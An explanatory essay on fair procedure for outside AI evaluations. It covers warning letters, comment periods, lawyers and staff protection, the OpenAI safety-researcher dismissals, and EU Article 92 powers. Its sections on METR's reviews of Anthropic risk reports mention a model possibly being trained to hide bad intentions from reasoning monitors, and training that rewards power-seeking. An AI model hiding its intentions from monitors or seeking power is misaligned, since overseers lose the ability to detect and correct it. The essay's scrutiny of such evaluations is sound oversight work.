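The six Salmon principles were meant for individuals, and a large AI company has little need of public money for its lawyers. Early notice of the allegations is the most useful part of the principles for AI evaluations, because misunderstandings are easier to fix while the tests are still running. None of the principles includes a right to read the draft report.

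### Maxwell and the warning letters

Showing people draft criticism before it is published is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In 1971 government inspectors who had investigated his company Pergamon Press concluded that he could not be relied on to run a public company properly. Maxwell went to court because they had not shown him this criticism first. One judge initially thought he had a strong case, but the Court of Appeal ruled against him in 1974. It held that the inspectors had to put the main allegations to him and listen to his answers, but did not have to show him their provisional conclusions.

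Robert Maxwell failed to establish a right to see and answer criticism before it was published, but inquiries came to allow this anyway, largely out of caution, and the practice became known as "Maxwellisation". After his death in 1991, it emerged that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds. The inspectors who criticised him had been right, but an inquiry can't know in advance which of its criticisms will hold up.

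The Inquiry Rules 2006 made this practice a duty for inquiries under the 2005 Act. Under rule 13, a report may not include explicit or significant criticism of anyone unless the chair has sent that person a warning letter and allowed a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter must state the proposed criticism, the facts behind it and the supporting evidence. The recipient must keep the letter confidential and cannot veto the report.

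### The Iraq Inquiry

Critics complain that Maxwellisation delays reports and makes them milder. Their main example is the inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which held its last public hearings in February 2011 and reported in July 2016. The inquiry was not held under the 2005 Act, but its chair, John Chilcot, let people answer his provisional criticisms. He was still waiting for some of their replies in August 2015, when families of soldiers killed in Iraq threatened to sue over the delay.

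Maxwellisation caused only part of the Chilcot inquiry's delay. Chilcot had planned to start sending the letters in late 2013, but first had to settle a long dispute with the government over how much he could publish from Cabinet records and Tony Blair's messages to George W. Bush. The final report also ran to 2.6 million words, which would have taken years to write under any procedure.

It is harder to tell whether the replies softened the report, because the letters and replies were confidential and the public can't compare the drafts with the published version. That version was still critical, finding that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

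Two reviews recommended using the letters more sparingly. In 2014 a House of Lords committee heard that the letters had added about six months to the inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, and proposed letting chairs decide when to send them. In 2016 barristers led by Andrew Green reported to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which was unhappy that the report on the collapse of the bank HBOS was late. They concluded that fairness doesn't require a separate round of comments at the end if people have already had a proper chance to answer the criticism while giving evidence.

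AI evaluators could follow this advice by, for example, discussing a weak filter with the engineers who run it and recording their explanation before reporting it. The company then couldn't fairly claim that the report took it by surprise.

### Publishing the reply

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, handles replies more openly. At the end of an audit, it meets agency officials to check that it has the key facts right. It then sends the agency a draft and normally allows up to 30 days for comment. The final report includes the agency's written comments and the GAO's answer to them. By law, the report must also describe and explain any significant changes the GAO made because of the comments. An agency can't delay publication by missing the deadline.

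Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, the country investigating an air crash sends its draft report to the other countries involved. These include the home countries of the airline and the manufacturer, which usually want to blame different things. If a country comments within 60 days, the investigators must either include the substance of its comments in the report or, if that country prefers, attach the comments.

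Investigators don't always comply. Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 157 people, without attaching the comments of the US National Transportation Safety Board, so the board put them on its own website. The board agreed that the plane's automatic control software had pushed the nose down, but thought the report paid too little attention to how the crew had responded. An AI developer could just as easily publish its own reply if an evaluator left it out.

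### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

METR and Anthropic have developed their own procedure over five reviews since October 2025. Each time, Anthropic wrote a risk report and METR then criticised it, so the exchange could change both documents. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It was released together with METR's criticism.

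METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one important correction that METR prompted to Anthropic's report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not punished the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such punishment could teach a model to hide its intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

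An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. The drop was mostly a good sign, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. But METR published only the final version, so readers knew some criticisms had been removed but not what most of them were.

METR solved this problem in its next review, which covered a report on Opus 4.6. It published one version about the draft it received on 11 February 2026 and another about Anthropic's revised draft of 3 March. The second version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists every issue METR removed after the revision: two significant, six minor and one already resolved in private correspondence. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's main argument considered only dangerous goals that arise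 during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), although earlier training stages might also produce them.

METR recommends that readers use the review of the original draft. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise submit a weak argument, let the evaluator repair it, and receive a favourable review that does not show how much help the argument needed.

Publishing both versions doesn't show readers everything. After Anthropic told METR privately about additional checks, METR downgraded one criticism, about training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR disclosed the downgrade and reported that an automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but readers can't examine the checks that reassured it. Anthropic's review before publication also led METR to reword one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

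The third review found a clear factual mistake. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools. Five initially thought this was likely or already possible. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

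METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that METR expected Anthropic to correct this. The updated version of the review therefore omits the objection made in the original.

Both versions included METR's main criticism, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. The most reassuring answer in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research.

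Anthropic could have vetoed this review and the one before it, but let METR publish both. It deserves credit, although an evaluator that knows about a veto may choose milder words without being asked. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to let the company redact text but not veto publication. Anthropic still had a veto over the fourth review. That review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR did make some minor changes after hearing from the company.

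### The dispute over "a factor of 2"

In the fifth review, in November, METR criticised the August report's figure for acceleration. The difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "roughly two" matters because Anthropic had set itself a threshold close to that number. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe it had reached this point.

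In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that the company seemed to have crossed it.

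This dispute was mainly about judgement, because METR had worked from Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic could have redacted its private estimate from METR's review but left it in, so readers could make the embarrassing comparison with the public report.

ETV Bharat reproduces the statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions. In it, he also wrote that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He did not address the criticism of the August report. The analysis he promised would also cover how Anthropic measured up to its safety policy.

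On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not concede that its models had crossed the threshold by July or that its August wording was misleading.

Anyone who relied on the August wording waited a long time for METR's correction. The report came out on 14 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and METR's review followed 83 days later. The report was already slightly dated when it came out, because it covered models only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's investigation took up most of the 83 days, so a shorter comment period would not have saved much time. Anthropic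 could have saved more by publishing its private estimate in August.

### A short check first, a full reply later

A 60-day comment period suits air accidents, because the wreckage doesn't change and investigations often take a year or more anyway. AI models can be replaced within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 29 days later. If a developer released a model every 29 days and had 60 days to comment on each evaluation, two newer models would be out before the public could read the evaluation of the first.

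The solution is to separate the correction of facts, which needs to happen before publication, from the argument about judgements, which can continue afterwards. One possible timetable is:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the developer its draft and the evidence for each criticism |
| 5 | The developer returns factual corrections, with evidence, and identifies any secrets |
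| 7 | The evaluator decides which corrections to accept and lists the changes |
| 8 | The evaluator publishes the report, the list and a one-page reply, if the developer has written one |
| 30 | The developer's full reply appears beside the report |
| 40 | The evaluator answers it and corrects any remaining mistakes |

In the example above, if the draft were ready on release day, the report would come out three weeks before the next model. If the evaluator finished testing eight days before release, people could read the report before they used the model.

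Five days is a short but realistic time for a developer to check a draft review for errors. METR gave Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on 25 February 2026, and six days later Anthropic returned a revised version of its own long risk report, which is much more work than checking someone else's draft. The exchange took 29 days from the first draft to publication, compared with 69 days for METR's first review and 63 for its third. All three reviews came out after the models were available to the public.

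A few more mistakes would probably get through a five-day check than a longer one. Suppose a 60-day comment period would catch one extra serious mistake in every ten reports. The other nine reports would each wait 52 more days without benefit, while the faulty one, if published after the five-day check, could be corrected by day 40. The shorter check therefore works well for an ordinary test result, but less well for an accusation that a company lied, because many people who see the accusation will never see the correction. The GAO's 30 days would be more reasonable for such an accusation, especially if no release depends on the report. A regulator that could fine the company should give it a fuller hearing, as in EU proceedings.

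Even five days for comments on a draft is sometimes too long. If evaluators find that a public model is helping people attack hospitals, they should tell the developer immediately and warn the hospitals without waiting for the developer's comments.

Developers could also try to delay publication by sending hundreds of trivial comments on the last afternoon. The evaluator should still be free to publish on day 8, note which comments it hasn't yet checked and deal with them by day 40. Evaluators that need the developer's approval to publish can't enforce these deadlines.

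## Should lawyers be in the room, and who protects the staff?

A developer that receives a critical draft will probably show it to its lawyers, and may want them present earlier, when evaluators question its engineers. British public inquiries and American air-accident investigations both examine disasters without ruling on legal liability, but they treat lawyers very differently.

### Core participants in British inquiries

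Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, the chair of an inquiry can make a willing person or organisation a "core participant". The chair must consider whether the candidate played a direct and significant role in the events, has a significant interest in them, or may face significant criticism. Victims can therefore have the same standing as the companies they blame. More than 500 of the core participants in the Grenfell inquiry were bereaved relatives, survivors and residents.

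A core participant can have a lawyer whom the inquiry formally recognises. The inquiry normally gives core participants the relevant evidence before the hearings, on condition that they keep it confidential. Their lawyers can make opening and closing statements and suggest questions, but the inquiry's own counsel asks most of the questions. A lawyer who wants to question someone else's witness must ask the chair's permission and say what the questions will cover. The chair can make core participants with similar interests share a lawyer, and can award public money to people who need help with legal costs.

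These rights let victims challenge a company's account, but they also let companies defend themselves at length. In January 2020 Richard Millett, the Grenfell inquiry's lead counsel, complained of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" because almost every company involved in refurbishing the tower had blamed others in its opening submissions. The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire, though the amount of evidence would have made it slow anyway.

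### Engineers as parties to air-accident investigations

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs help from the manufacturer, which knows the aircraft best. The NTSB can admit the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to the investigation as "parties". The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes these investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" and sets strict conditions for taking part.

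A party to an NTSB investigation must have some connection to the accident and must supply qualified technical staff, preferably people not directly involved in it. Representatives may not hold legal positions or also represent claimants or insurers. Only the aviation regulator has a right to take part, and according to NTSB guidance, nobody can appeal the agency's choice of parties. Each representative signs a form certifying that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation, although the facts they learn may later reach a court.

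Parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB does its own analysis without them. According to slides from the National Academies, parties can also file their own analyses in the public record, and the board's five members must deliberate in public.

A party that withholds information or disobeys the investigators can lose its place in an investigation. The NTSB removed Tesla from one in April 2018 for releasing information about a fatal crash before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The company couldn't end the investigation by leaving, because the NTSB can subpoena evidence, enter property and take records.

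Lawyers can still help individual witnesses. Anyone the NTSB interviews may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer. The representative can advise the witness, but can't add to the testimony or argue on behalf of the witness's employer. The investigator can remove a representative who does either.

### RAND's criticism of the party system

The party system depends on experts whose employers may soon be defendants. After USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board, Boeing suggested that the crew had probably caused the fatal rudder movement, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. The NTSB took more than four years to conclude that the rudder had most likely jammed and moved the wrong way.

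The board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to study the system. Salon (1999) reported the main arguments at the time. Defenders thought that because every party had a conflict of interest, the parties' rival interests would produce balanced findings. Critics replied that the NTSB did too little to make companies disclose information that could incriminate them.

*Safety in the Skies*, the RAND study (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or appear to do so. RAND was most worried about complex accidents, where investigators depend most on the manufacturer's expertise. A summary in *The Book Shelf*, an air-safety group's page, adds that parties did not always volunteer information, and that people outside the party system should be able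 to ask the board to reconsider its findings.

Congressional Research Service (2006) described continuing worries that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

The argument for this system is weaker for AI because an evaluation often has only one party. Boeing's engineers had to persuade investigators who were also listening to the airline and the pilots. When an OpenAI engineer explains a model's behaviour to METR, the others in the room may not know enough to disagree. After an incident, evaluators could bring in the victim's engineers, such as Hugging Face's in the July attack. For a routine test, they would need an independent specialist who has worked on similar models.

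### Matching the procedure to the stakes

The American model suits a technical question that engineers can settle together, but the British one is better when people may lose their reputations. *Mathews v Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case, offers a way to work out how much procedure a particular decision needs.

George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when the government decided that he was no longer disabled. Officials had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors and let him reply in writing, but offered an oral hearing only after they had stopped the payments. He argued that the hearing should have come first. The court weighed three factors:

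1. How much the decision affects the person's interests.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the court thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and that he could recover the missing payments if he won later. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure. The disagreement shows how much the answer depends on estimates of harm and error.

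The constitutional rule binds governments, not private evaluators, but its three factors are still useful for deciding what an AI developer should get.

An advisory report usually does the developer little harm, since the developer can still disagree and release its model. Most mistakes in the report will concern technical facts, which the developer's engineers can correct in writing. The developer needs a chance to check the draft, and perhaps a lawyer to identify confidential material, but it doesn't need a hearing.

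A public finding of misconduct, for example that managers knowingly switched off a safeguard and lied about it, could lead to people losing their jobs and expose the company to lawsuits. It also depends on what people knew and intended, which evaluators can easily misjudge from a few messages. In such cases, the company and the accused managers should know the allegation and the evidence, have separate lawyers, and be able to suggest questions for witnesses. The investigator should still control the questioning, as in a British inquiry, because otherwise a wealthy company could exhaust a small evaluation team.

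An order that blocks a release has the largest immediate cost. Suppose a one-month block costs the developer $500 million, and a full hearing with lawyers would reduce the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model from 10% to 4%. The hearing would save an average of $30 million, easily enough to justify the lawyers. If a mistaken advisory report cost the developer only $1 million, the same reduction in errors would save an average of $60,000, which might be less than the lawyers' fees.

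But the public could suffer if the developer could release a dangerous model during the hearing. American courts have long allowed governments to act before a hearing in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could order 47 barrels of allegedly rotten poultry destroyed without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly impose a short temporary block, hold a hearing within days, and lift the block if it couldn't defend its evidence. Private evaluators have no such power unless a law or contract gives it to them.

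Soon after the *Mathews* ruling, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that its three factors ignore the value people place on taking part in decisions about themselves. Even if an interview is unlikely to change a finding against an engineer, she will have more reason to accept the result as legitimate if the evaluators listened to her first.

### How lawyers can help or obstruct

A good lawyer can prevent unfair questions. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer why she disabled a monitor, when the monitor had crashed and she had failed to restart it. A nervous engineer might start defending a choice she never made. Her lawyer could ask the evaluator to first establish what had happened.

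Lawyers also protect witnesses from incriminating themselves. METR can't force anyone to talk, but it also can't grant immunity, and a court might later obtain its interview notes. An engineer who may have falsified a safety record should get legal advice before answering questions about it.

Protecting witnesses against self-incrimination can cause delay. Early in the second phase of the Grenfell inquiry, lawyers for several companies and their staff said the witnesses might refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. The hearings stopped for about a month until the attorney general promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' oral evidence against them. The inquiry then got its testimony, but three witnesses from Arconic's French business stayed away, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings.

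Coaching is hard to detect because a lawyer can properly help a witness prepare by showing her old documents and explaining the procedure. But if the same company lawyer prepares ten engineers, they may all give the same careful account. Evaluators can reduce this risk by interviewing people early and comparing what they say with records made before anyone expected an investigation.

Legal privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers secret when they are seeking legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw a filter fail can't make the failure privileged by telling the company's lawyer about it. But if the lawyer hires an expert to investigate the failure, the company may claim that the expert's report is privileged.

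Lawyers can make it harder for a company to learn from an incident, as has happened in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often ran the response to a data breach and discouraged investigators from writing down conclusions or recommendations, for fear that these would surface in a lawsuit. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but an AI developer has much the same incentive after an incident.

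Reuters reports that METR's embedded team at Anthropic has no access to legally privileged information. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because in American courts a company that shows privileged documents to an outsider can lose the privilege, and people suing it could then demand the documents too. The exclusion does little harm if it covers only legal advice, but it would be much more serious if Anthropic's lawyers ran its incident investigations and treated the results as privileged.

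The NTSB is stricter about this. A party that reviews its own procedures after an accident must tell the investigators about the review and hand over the findings. The party must mark anything privileged, and the board then decides whether the material is relevant and whether the public needs to see it. A less drastic option is for Anthropic to keep its lawyers' advice secret but record the facts of every incident in a separate document that METR can read. METR could also report how often privilege kept it from seeing something it had asked for.

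### When the company's lawyer isn't yours

A company's lawyer represents the company. In *Upjohn Co. v United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers during an internal investigation. The company, not the employee, can waive that privilege. Company lawyers in the US therefore usually start an interview by warning the employee that they aren't the employee's personal lawyers.

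An engineer might say her manager told her to skip a test, while the manager says the engineer forgot to run it. The company may prefer the manager's version. If the same company lawyer sits in on both interviews, the engineer has little reason to contradict her boss.

Staff can also know things that their employer leaves out. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had replied to an earlier congressional letter on 31 August without mentioning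 the warnings. An evaluator who spoke only to people chosen by the executives might not have heard about them either.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

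The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the staff named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

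Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokeswoman said the use of Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

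The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says a manager told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
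- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

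The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI can't prove a leak in public without repeating the secret, and may have legal reasons to say little about former staff. But it could have told the three privately, in writing, what they had done wrong. The disappearing messages don't prove anything either. Korbak calls them standard security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also removed records that might have cleared the researchers. A neutral person could have examined OpenAI's evidence without publishing any secrets.

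The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a dispute with the company and nobody has surveyed its staff, but the fear would be understandable when employees don't know which conversations led to the dismissals. The three asked OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

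The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent their letter on 29 October. They asked OpenAI's chief executive to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else over safety concerns. According to Constantin, they asked for answers by 13 November.

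### Talking to evaluators without risking a job

The AI Evaluator Forum and METR want private interviews with staff, which would keep managers out of the room. That may not be enough to protect staff if the evaluator then needs the company's permission to use what they said.

Under an agreement with OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research is to work inside the company for four months. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

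Some check on hearsay is sensible, because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the records itself, it can publish the fact without involving her. If it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, the question may reveal who talked, especially if only four people knew. OpenAI can also decline, in which case readers will learn that something is missing but not what. A better rule would let Apollo publish a claim as unconfirmed if two employees made it separately, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

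Apollo's agreement is one of four that OpenAI signed with outside assessors on 16 November. The three dismissed researchers think these arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things and fall short of Altman's promise in September. Their grievance may bias them, but thezvi also notes that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. An employee on a short list of approved contacts has little anonymity.

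Protection from retaliation must still apply months after an interview, when a manager could fire someone for a reason that sounds unrelated. The American law protecting employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud is a useful model. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still have fired someone for leaking secrets, but it would have had to show its evidence to a judge or another neutral person.

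California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the protected channels. A developer could fill much of this gap by contract, giving staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator, approving a secure way to do it, and promising that nobody will lose their job for staying within those limits. An outside law firm could keep records of the conversations, and managers could see them only if a dispute arose.

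### Legal risks for evaluators

Evaluators also face legal risks. An invited evaluator typically signs a confidentiality agreement, and the developer could sue if it thinks a report reveals too much. Even a weak lawsuit could use up a small nonprofit's money and its researchers' time. The Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. A developer could provide that protection by giving up the right to sue over honest criticism and keeping only claims for deliberate or careless disclosure of its secrets.

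Researchers who test a public model without an invitation have even less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading generative AI developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The companies' terms of service generally banned attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, even though safety research may require them. Anyone who broke the terms risked losing their account or legal action.

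Developers have reasons for these bans. A criminal trying to get instructions for a weapon may look much like a researcher checking whether the model will provide them, and could claim to be doing research if caught. But a ban also lets a company shut out a critic. If the company suspends a researcher's account halfway through a study, the researcher may be unable to repeat the tests or show that a fault still exists.

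Safety evaluators could be sued, as researchers studying social media have been. In 2023 the social network X, which Musk later merged with xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the site. X accused the group of breaking its terms of service by scraping posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group still spent eight months defending itself, and a judge might have been less sympathetic to someone who had extracted dangerous instructions from a model.

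More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in March 2024. The proposal behind the call has a legal part, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly, and a technical part, which protects their accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that developers don't choose only friendly ones. Researchers who lost an account could appeal.

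A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, who could still bring cases, so Stanford HAI wants policymakers to make a safe harbour a priority. Ordinary security researchers already have some protection, because the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. It is less clear that this policy covers someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice or helps with a crime, because no computer's security is at stake.

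The US Copyright Office considered a narrower legal protection in 2024, which would have exempted AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks. It recommended against the exemption that October, partly because the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control over platforms and accounts, which a change to copyright law wouldn't fix. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fix those difficulties either, because it deals with auditors that a company hires and makes no commitments to researchers working without a company's invitation.

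## What do laws require, and who checks the evaluators?

Private evaluators work under contracts that a developer can refuse to sign, but the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a model without the developer's consent and fine a company that withholds access. American law is weaker so far. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor, and California regulates who may work as one. Congress has debated several bills but passed none.

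### How the EU can examine a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, if the developer's documents haven't settled the question. The office can also investigate "systemic risks", dangers from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU, and a formal alert from the EU's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

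This power took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* notes. Enforcement starts a year later for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers replace their best models so quickly that few of today's most capable ones will benefit from the delay.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. It allows the European Commission to demand a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state. The Commission can ask for everything an employee can access. By contrast, METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't see the model's architecture.

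The regulation also covers ways a developer could obstruct an evaluation without openly refusing it. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, so a developer can't formally comply by providing access that is too slow to use. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

### Who counts as independent in the EU

The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of their interests. *Article 68* requires each expert to have expertise in AI, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work diligently and objectively. Under the European Commission's 2025 rules for the panel, public money pays for work that the AI Office requests.

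The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider, looking back at least 12 months, and whether the Commission itself has hired the expert before, since an evaluator could come to depend too much on work from a regulator as well as from a company.

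METR would be an awkward candidate because it has agreements with several developers and already has a contract with the European AI Office. Under the 2026 rules, the Commission must take such ties into account, but they don't automatically disqualify a candidate. This flexibility is probably necessary in such a small field. Because of it, the Commission's first few appointments will show what "independent of any provider" means in practice.

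A developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. This test is much harder to meet than the English one, which requires only a real possibility of bias. It prevents developers from delaying an evaluation with weak objections, but it could also leave in place an expert who may not meet the criteria.

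### How a developer can defend itself in the EU

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to follow these steps:

1. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
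2. If the developer asks, it opens the case file, with other parties' secrets redacted.
3. It gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
4. It decides whether to impose a fine.

The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The court may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the copy of Article 101 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

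The evidence against one developer may include secrets that belong to a rival or another witness. AI evaluators also have this problem, and the rules on access to the file handle it well. They let a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted documents, but forbid them to pass the contents on to the developer that hired them. Any of these advisers who takes a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission.

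Private evaluators could copy this arrangement. An outside specialist hired by the developer could check whether the test questions were fair without revealing them to the developer.

Anyone who wants to keep a document out of the file may have to justify each claim of secrecy and describe what the redaction hides. The Commission can reject the claim, but must give the document's owner at least a week to object. AI evaluators have no such arbiter when they disagree with a developer about redactions. But the EU procedure governs what the accused company sees, and neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation.

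The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model. Article 94 gives the developer the same rights as sellers of other regulated products. These rights include being told the reasons for the order and normally having at least 10 working days to respond before it is issued. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer broke the law.

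### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

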